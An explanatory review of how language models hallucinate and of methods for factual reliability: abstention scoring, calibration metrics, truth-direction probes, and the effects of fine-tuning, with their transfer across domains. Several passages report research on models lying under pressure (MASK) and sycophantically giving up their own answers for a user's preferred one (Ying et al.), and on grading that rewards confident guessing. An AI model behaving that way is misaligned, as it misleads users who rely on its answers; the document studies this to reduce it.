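# Domain-general and domain-specific methods for making language models factually reliable

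## What factual reliability means and how transfer between domains is tested

Large language models learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it, and developers then train them further to act as assistants. These assistants answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

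Methods for reducing such errors fall into two groups. A domain is a body of questions that differs from others in subject, and sometimes in task type or difficulty. A domain-specific method needs data or documents from the domain where people will use it, such as a collection of medical papers for medical questions. Developers intend a domain-general method to work in domains that its training left out. For example, they might train a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer to a trivia question, and expect it to do the same with questions about tax law. How well a method transfers between domains determines how much labeled data each new use requires. It also bears on the theoretical question of whether truthfulness in a language model is one learnable property, several, or a mixture.

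### Three abilities

The word "truthfulness" covers having the right answer, recognizing whether one has it, and saying what one holds to be true. If a user asks for the maximum dose of a drug, a model that hasn't learned the figure can still avoid a false answer by recognizing that it doesn't have it. But even a model that has learned the figure can give a different one because the user confidently suggested it first.

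Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that measures a model's accuracy separately from its honesty. They ask the model neutral questions about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. If its answer stays consistent across repetitions, they treat it as the model's "belief", which here means only a stable pattern of answers. They measure accuracy by comparing this belief with the facts. To measure honesty, they pressure the model to state a falsehood and compare its statement with its belief.

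Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This does not show that more computation causes dishonesty, because the models also differ in post-training (the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Ren and colleagues think design choices of that sort explain the better honesty scores. But models can clearly gain knowledge without becoming more honest. One weakness of the honesty score is that it penalizes only lies, so evasive answers also raise it.

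A model can also become better at judging whether it knows an answer without becoming more accurate. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to state how confident it was. Its stated confidence became far more informative about whether its answers were correct, while its accuracy rose by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error. The lack of a clear gain in accuracy is expected, because the training answers were the model's own most frequent answers, right or wrong, and contained no new facts.

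A model can answer incorrectly even when it has the relevant knowledge and nobody is pressuring it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, then found prompts with the same meaning that produced wrong answers, sometimes with high certainty. They also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to change its output. Steering reduced these hallucinations by as much as 22%, compared with less than 8% when the model lacked the knowledge. Simhi and colleagues call such errors "dishonest" because the output departs from the model's knowledge. Ren and colleagues reserve "lying" for statements that are also intended to mislead, so the two papers measure different things under similar names.

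### Right, wrong and abstained

When a factual question has one correct answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong, or abstain (decline to answer). Many tests record only the share of right answers, so they score errors and abstentions the same. Kalai and colleagues point out that this grading rewards guessing. A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

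Once researchers count abstentions separately, they can compute a hallucination rate, but they disagree about what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, 60% of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly, or 37.5% of the 80 questions it attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper for general readers, divides by all questions. The medical benchmark *MedMemoryBench* (2026) divides by the questions not answered correctly, as do Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, who also include partially correct answers in the denominator. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by the questions attempted for one of its two rates.

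The choice can reverse a ranking. In the table below, models A and B are invented, and the other two rows use OpenAI's published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 37.5% |
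| B | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 75% | 16% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 33% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 99% | 76% |

Model B makes half as many errors as model A, but its error rate out of questions not answered correctly is higher. It answers more questions correctly, and when it doesn't, it more often gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The error rate out of all questions depends on both how often a model answers correctly and how often it abstains otherwise, so it is useful for estimating how many false statements to expect. The error rate out of questions not answered correctly comes closer to measuring abstention alone, though for model B it is based on only 20 questions, which may also be the hardest ones.

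The two OpenAI models have nearly the same accuracy, 22% and 24%, but very different error rates. Similarly, a method that turned half of model A's wrong answers into abstentions would halve its error rate over all questions, from 30% to 15%, without adding any right answers. Because a model can also abstain too often, *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) combines accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions into one score, 2c/(2c + 2i + a), where c, i and a count correct, incorrect and abstained answers. Model A scores 0.56. An abstention adds half as much to the denominator as an error, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

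### Measuring confidence

Some methods have the model, or a detector attached to it, score each answer from 0 to 1. These scores can be good or bad in two unrelated ways.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

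$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. Say a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten with confidence 0.6, of which five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

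Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. For a score that detects errors, the comparison is reversed, and wrong answers should score higher. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means the score tends to rank answers in the wrong order. For example, if two right answers have confidence scores of 0.99 and 0.94 and two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0.93, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

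If a model gives its two right answers confidence scores of 0.99 and 0.97 and its two wrong answers 0.95 and 0.93, every right answer outranks every wrong one, and the AUROC is 1. But the model is far too confident, because its average confidence is 0.96 and only half its answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.46. Conversely, a model that states 0.5 every time and is right half the time has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

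Steyvers and colleagues produced a milder version of the overconfident case. They sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the model to report how often its answers agreed. On grade-school math problems, the resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 but an ECE of 0.37, because the model's answers often agreed even when they were wrong. They then replaced each level of agreement with the accuracy they had observed at that level. ECE fell to 0.04, while AUROC changed little, to 0.76.

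If a method still ranks answers well in a new domain but is too confident there, researchers can use a modest sample of labeled answers to rescale its scores and correct the overconfidence. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot change AUROC, so it cannot help a method that ranks answers poorly in the new domain.

### The methods

Domain fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from one subject, such as medical questions and answers. It mainly affects whether the model has the right answer. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 studies, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) credit domain-specific customization with improving factual consistency.

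Curated retrieval leaves the model unchanged and controls what it reads. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. "Curated" means someone has chosen the collection to search, such as a database of court decisions. The method can fail if the search misses the right document or the model misreads it.

Abstention training teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong. One method samples many answers to each training question and, if none is correct, changes the question's label to "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers per question in the version they used as a baseline in *TruthRL*. Because models differ in which questions they can answer correctly, each model needs its own labels.

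Confidence training, as in Steyvers et al., teaches a model to give each answer an accurate confidence score. The user or the surrounding software then handles the low-scoring answers.

In self-verification, a model checks its own answer by resampling, questioning or critique. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, describe two well-known variants. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses and looks for inconsistencies between them, on the theory that made-up details vary from sample to sample. Semantic entropy groups sampled responses by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Neither method needs labeled data from the domain, but both miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

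Probing uses the model's activations instead of its words. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from labeled examples, such as true and false statements. If a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, the model has a direction in activation space along which they differ, called a truth direction. A probe does not change the model's answers by itself, but a system can use it to withhold answers.

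### The transfer matrix

The standard test of transfer trains a method on each domain in turn and tests every resulting version on every domain. The scores form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. An invented example with three domains and AUROC as the score:

| Trained on | Tested on medicine | Tested on law | Tested on history |
|---|---|---|---|
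| Medicine | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| History | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The diagonal holds performance within a domain and averages 0.80. The other six cells hold performance across domains and average 0.60. The difference is the transfer gap, here 0.20. With n domains, and s_ij as the score of the version trained on domain i and tested on domain j, the definition that Vaddi and Vaddi give comes to

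$$\text{transfer gap} = \frac{\sum_{i} s_{ii}}{n} - \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij}}{n^2 - n}$$

Vaddi and Vaddi tested probes that read a sparse set of neurons, in five models and six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 within domains and 0.563 across them, a gap of 0.220. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the margin above chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of more than three quarters. Their figure of about 28% for the loss of discriminative power understates this because it measures the drop relative to zero rather than to chance.

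An average over 30 cells can also hide large differences. Probes trained on science questions scored 0.722 on legal ones, while those trained on computer code scored 0.470 on general knowledge, slightly worse than guessing. It helps to compare the scores in each column with its diagonal cell, where the probe was trained and tested on the same domain. Even probes trained on code scored only 0.585 on code, so a poor score on code from a probe trained on another domain is little evidence about transfer.

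The same layout works for trained abstention or trained confidence, but the sign of the gap is reversed for measures such as ECE, where lower is better. Self-verification by resampling has no training domain and therefore no rows, so the comparison is between its scores in different domains.

### What makes a domain new

In an off-diagonal cell, the training and test data often differ in several ways at once. In the study by Vaddi and Vaddi, the legal task is to identify the holding of a court case, the financial task is to identify the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task is to find security flaws. If a probe fails to transfer between law and finance, the cause may be the change of subject or the change of task. Vaddi and Vaddi suspect that the type of reasoning matters more than the content.

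Steyvers and colleagues test transfer to new subjects separately from transfer to a new task. To test new subjects, they give their trained models medical and legal questions, some of which also use new answer formats. In the new task, the model must pick which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

Differences in difficulty between domains are easier to overlook. A model that states a confidence of 0.8 on every answer has an ECE of 0 in a domain where it gets 80% right and 0.3 in one where it gets 50% right, though it behaves the same way in both. Steyvers and colleagues warn that shifts in difficulty can also change AUROC.

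Finally, the test data may involve a new motive to mislead. To collect cases of sycophantic lying for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions plainly, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They kept the cases where the model gave up its own answer for the user's. They also made a set in which the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement goes against what the user expects. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than guessing on these two sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The same probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, so a change of subject does not explain the failure.

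### What three hypotheses predict

If truthfulness is one shared property, a probe trained in any domain should detect it in the others, and the cells off the diagonal should nearly match those on it. Those cells should be near 0.5 if each domain has its own separate property. There could also be a mixture, with some signals that work everywhere, some that work in a few related domains and some that work in only one. Transfer would then be good between some pairs of domains and weak between others. Ying and colleagues argue for this third view, which they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to training methods. If truthfulness is shared, training a model to abstain on trivia should help about as much in medicine.

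Poor transfer in the matrix is limited evidence for separate properties, because a probe can miss a signal that the domains share. Suppose a model has one internal signal that tracks truth in every domain and a stronger one that tracks it only in medicine. A probe trained on medical statements will rely on the stronger signal and fail in law. Accidental features of the training set, such as its phrasing, can also make a probe fail in other domains. Ying and colleagues therefore also trained one probe on all their domains together. It performed well on every one, including the two sets on which the other probes had failed. Good transfer is also inconclusive, because domain-specific signals may exist alongside a general one.

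A probe trained jointly on several domains can appear general without using any signal the domains share, because it can add up local signals that are each active in only one domain. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A stricter test leaves one domain out of the joint training and then tests the probe on it.

| Hypothesis | Train on one domain, test on another | Train on all domains together | Train on all but one, test on that one |
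|---|---|---|---|
| One shared property | Nearly as good as within a domain | Good everywhere | Good |
| Separate properties | Near guessing | Can still be good, by adding up local signals | Near guessing |
| Mixture | Good for some pairs, poor for others | Good everywhere | Depends on what the missing domain shares with the rest |

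## What theory predicts should transfer

A language model's ability to answer questions, its ability to judge whether it knows an answer, and its internal representation of statements as true or false may transfer between domains to different degrees. Theorists have mostly treated the three separately. Learning theory explains why a model will lack some answers, and the way answers are scored explains why it might guess when it lacks one. A small mathematical model of training shows one way a language model could form a truth direction, which is a direction in its internal representations that separates true statements from false ones.

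### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model that has learned how numbers work can infer that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Arbitrary facts cannot be inferred from other training data. One of their examples is that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that was not trained on this fact has no basis for distinguishing it from the many false alternatives.

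A method due to Alan Turing estimates the total probability of the facts missing from a training set, even though nobody can list them. The estimate is the share of items in the training set whose fact appears exactly once. If one item is removed, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once, so this share approximates how often the next fact would be new.

Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in new text concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A model that matches those frequencies will make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible dates, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

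Kalai and Vempala proved this for text generated without a prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

The error rate is the fraction of all responses, including abstentions, that are wrong. N is the number of training examples, sr is the number of facts seen only once in training divided by N, and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ.

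If a model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once, then sr is 0.20, the second term is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The model must give false birthdays in at least 18% of its responses, minus its miscalibration. With only a million examples and the same sr, the third term grows to 0.12 and the lower bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and Vempala's original formula gives no useful bound for birthdays because, at the same 99% certainty, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which is more than sr. The original formula suits facts with far more false variants, such as who ate what and where.

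In these formulas, "miscalibration" means the gap between how often the model produces certain responses and how often they occur in its training text. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by scaling some probabilities up or down. A model that answers "I don't know" about every unseen birthday is badly miscalibrated in this sense, since people who write about birthdays usually give a date, but its stated confidence can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

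The proofs assume error-free training data and a single way of writing each fact. Relaxing these assumptions would generally raise the error rate, so they do not weaken the lower bound. The assumption that correct answers are independent matters more. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors about lunches missing from its training data.

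### A separate lower bound for each kind of fact

Kalai and Vempala also show that each kind of fact has its own lower bound on the hallucination rate, which depends on the share of those facts that appear only once in training. Country capitals appear often in training text, so their bound is near zero. An obscure person's birthday may appear only in an obituary, so the bound for such birthdays can be higher. If the facts are arbitrary, learning one kind doesn't help a model predict another. Knowledge should therefore not transfer, and methods that work by supplying facts, such as fine-tuning on medical text or retrieval from a legal database, should reduce errors mainly on the facts they supply.

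However, real subjects mix arbitrary and systematic facts. A model may have to look up or memorize a recommended dose per kilogram, but multiplying it by a patient's weight is arithmetic, and better arithmetic would help in engineering too. The theory does not specify how much of medicine or law is arbitrary and how much is systematic.

Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument that covers both kinds of error. Any language model can serve as an answer checker that accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff and rejects it otherwise. They test this checker on an even mixture of valid responses and random errors. If the checker accepts a false response, the model also produces that response fairly often. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the checker's error rate, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections.

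A checker can fail because the facts have no pattern, as with birthdays, or because the model represents the pattern badly, as with counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Counting letters is hard for language models because they process text in chunks of several letters, and spelling words out would help with almost any word. Fixing a poor representation can therefore transfer widely, whereas supplying one person's birthday doesn't help a model with anyone else's.

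A low bound does not guarantee that a model will make few errors. Few references to books and articles should appear only once in the training data, because authors and publishers advertise their work in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the 2025 paper, suggest that poor representation could be the cause. They point out that a database of titles would be more reliable than a neural network. Kalai and Vempala had drawn a similar conclusion about consulting a database, even one built only from the training data. Retrieval could therefore help even with facts the model was trained on.

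### How well the lower bound describes real models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They used movie records with six entries, such as actor, director and year, and simple models that predict each entry from the one before. Each model learned from 10,000 records and generated 10,000 new ones. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were hallucinations rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is half the rise expected from a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound allows a lower hallucination rate when miscalibration is higher.

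Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned language models on short biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. When they treated the bound as an equation, its coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. Their results therefore support the direction of the relationship, but are not enough to predict the error rate in a new domain from the number of facts seen only once.

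Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops innovating, and more training data alone does not eliminate hallucination while the model still innovates.

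Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, regardless of whether what it says is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts, which rules out the inferences that might let knowledge transfer. The separation between domains therefore follows partly from these assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) still starts from the same bound and the same division of facts.

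Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to models that match the frequencies of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from those frequencies.

### When answering pays

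Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the errors that remain after post-training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering pays when its expected score is above zero:

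$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \;\iff\; p(1-t) > (1-p)t \;\iff\; p > t$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If the chance is 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

The rule is to answer only when p, the probability of being correct, exceeds the threshold t. Only p depends on the question, so the same rule applies to chemistry and history. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets t to zero in every subject, so guessing raises the expected score on all such tests. Training or selecting models by these scores could produce one general habit of guessing. If so, teaching a model to abstain in one subject might weaken the habit in every subject.

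The scoring argument makes this plausible but does not prove it. A model could earn as much reward in training by learning a narrow rule, such as abstaining on questions about minor athletes. A general threshold also helps little without a good estimate of p. Suppose a model applies a threshold of 0.75 to legal questions but puts its chance of being right at 0.85 when it is really 0.6. It will answer those questions and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

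In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 short factual questions together with the scoring rule. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, so they could adjust their willingness to guess. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Either they overestimated their chances or they did not apply the threshold strictly enough, and the scores do not show which. The averages also do not show whether the models adjusted equally well in different subjects.

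The same test shows how grading affects the incentive to abstain. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, because the model abstained on some questions it had answered correctly. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, a similar procedure raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55.

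Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, and a wrong load limit for an elevator is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A model that used the same threshold for medicine as for trivia might therefore guess too readily in medicine, even if the habit of abstaining below the threshold transferred perfectly.

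### From thresholds to stated confidence

Developers could train a model with this scoring rule by giving it a different threshold in each question. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs for *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the model's abstentions barely changed with the threshold. They then had the model state its confidence and derived a reward that covers all thresholds at once.

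From here on, p is the confidence the model states, q is its true chance of being right, and v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores first need rescaling, because the penalty t/(1−t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. Multiplying all three scores by 2(1−t) and adding 2t−1 gives 1 for a right answer, 2t−1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This doesn't change the best choice at any given threshold.

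The surrounding software then applies the threshold: it accepts the answer if t is at most p and abstains if t is higher. An accepted answer scores 2v−1, which is 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives

$$\int_0^p (2v-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = p(2v-1) + (p-p^2) = 2pv - p^2$$

Since v is 1 with probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p−q)². The second term is zero when p equals q and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 or 0.3 earns 0.27. The first term, q², also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right.

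This reward favors discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half its questions and a 0.1 chance on the rest. If it states 0.5 confidence every time, it is calibrated overall and earns 0.25 on average. If it states 0.9 and 0.1 on the appropriate questions, it earns 0.41.

The thresholds don't have to be weighted equally. Wu and colleagues show that reporting the true chance is still best under any weighting that includes all thresholds. Putting more weight near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident errors more severely.

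The formula is the same in every domain, but it only determines which confidence would be best. A model could learn to state low confidence on long algebra problems because it often gets them wrong, but problem length would be a useless cue for questions about case law. Another model might learn to use an internal signal of uncertainty that works in both subjects. Both models could earn high rewards on algebra, so the derivation alone does not predict which one training will produce.

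### How a truth direction can form

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that training on text produces a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, the next claim on it is also more likely to be false. A model can therefore predict what follows better if it keeps track of whether the text has been true so far. This idea is close to the persona hypothesis that models learn to imitate truthful and untruthful kinds of writers.

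They test the idea on artificial sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and random in the rest. If the set of possible attributes is very large, knowing whether a sequence is truthful saves up to −ρ log₂ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits when predicting the second attribute. This is 1 bit if half the sequences are truthful and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

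A one-layer transformer learned to use this information. It retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the first subject and compares that attribute with the one in the text. When they match, parts of the two signals cancel and leave a shorter activation vector. The network then rescales its vectors to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the model more confident in its next prediction after a true statement.

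When 99% of the training sequences were truthful, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. It never appeared in fully trained versions whose data contained no false sequences, though it did appear in a simplified version with fixed attention.

The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report of two canceled meetings would contain two events labeled false, so the pattern is not direct evidence that false claims occur together.

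Experiments with Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, fit the hypothesis better. The model was about 4.6 times less likely to complete a sentence correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering it along the difference between true and false statements made the correct completion more likely, even after false context. These tests used a single relation, the language a person speaks.

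Ravfogel and colleagues also found a truth direction in small transformers they trained on natural sentences, but each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, and they left generalization between relations to future work. Whether a truth direction generalizes could depend on how falsehoods cluster in the training text. A single signal would help prediction in every subject if unreliable writers are wrong about everything, but narrower signals would help more if, for example, a website is wrong about vaccines but right about football. The hypothesis allows for either, or a mixture.

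Even a mechanism shared by every domain would depend on the model's knowledge of each one, because it compares a statement with a fact the model has memorized. In a domain where the model has memorized little, the mechanism has little to compare statements with. If the model has memorized a common misconception, the misconception will count as true, because Ravfogel and colleagues define truth as the attribute most often paired with a subject in training.

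Their account also covers only pretraining. Ying and colleagues found that the direction for sycophantic lying was more closely aligned with other truth directions before post-training than after. A truth signal that transfers well in a base model may therefore transfer less well in the assistant built from it.

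## Experiments that add domain knowledge by fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune a language model for a subject such as medicine or law in two main ways. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in ordinary documents, such as journal articles, as it did in its original training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from prompts paired with good responses, such as exam questions and their answers. Both change the model's weights and can add facts. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model how to respond, and trains it to give an answer even if it didn't already have the relevant fact.

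Theory predicts that adding arbitrary facts to a model has little benefit beyond the facts themselves. Since 2024, several experiments have tested whether it also makes the model less reliable on facts it had already learned.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied closed-book questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if the model always got it right and "unknown" if it never did, with two levels in between. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

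The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, including questions about kinds of fact that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Stopping the training early prevented much of this, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. The study used only one model.

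In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in, and kept other highly known facts for testing. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

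The smallest model learned the question format in one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The two larger models scored 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

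| Training of the smallest model | New facts learned | Test facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none given | 96% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | 93% | 91% |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, which is useful if a developer wants to change the style of answers without adding knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues also write, in an appendix, that limiting training to the attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only one part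 of the block is safe to train. Their results for the smallest model do not show this, so the advice is uncertain for larger ones.

Self-distillation allows the model to learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then penalized the model for departing from the copy's predictions while it learned the rest:

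$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\bigr)$$

The KL term measures how much the model's probabilities for the next piece of text differ from the copy's, averaged over the training text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also rescales the probabilities before comparing them. With methods that instead limited how much the weights could change, accuracy on the test facts was between 78% and 84%.

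Leaving unknown facts out of the training data also lowered accuracy on some test facts. These facts were "weakly known": the model never gave the right answer as its first choice but sometimes produced it when sampled. The model got about 16% of them right before training and about 14% after training on the mixture, but only 4 or 5% after training only on highly known facts.

### Why new facts damage old ones

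Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations: the model might learn a general habit of answering when it doesn't know, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones that it represents similarly. To tell these apart, they taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

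The model completely learned both the plausible names and the random identifiers. But a million plausible names lowered its accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while a million random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. If the cause were a general habit of guessing or limited capacity, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases. With 10,000 new facts, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 points for random identifiers, through two kinds of partly scrambled names, to 10.3 points for plausible names. Even before fine-tuning, the model represented the kinds that would lower accuracy more as more similar to real cities.

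A simple model of memory explains why similarity would matter. Suppose the network stores each subject as a vector k and each answer as a vector u, and gives the answer with the highest score for the subject. If it trains on a new subject j with answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject h changes by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\bigl(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\bigr)\,(k_j \cdot k_h)$$

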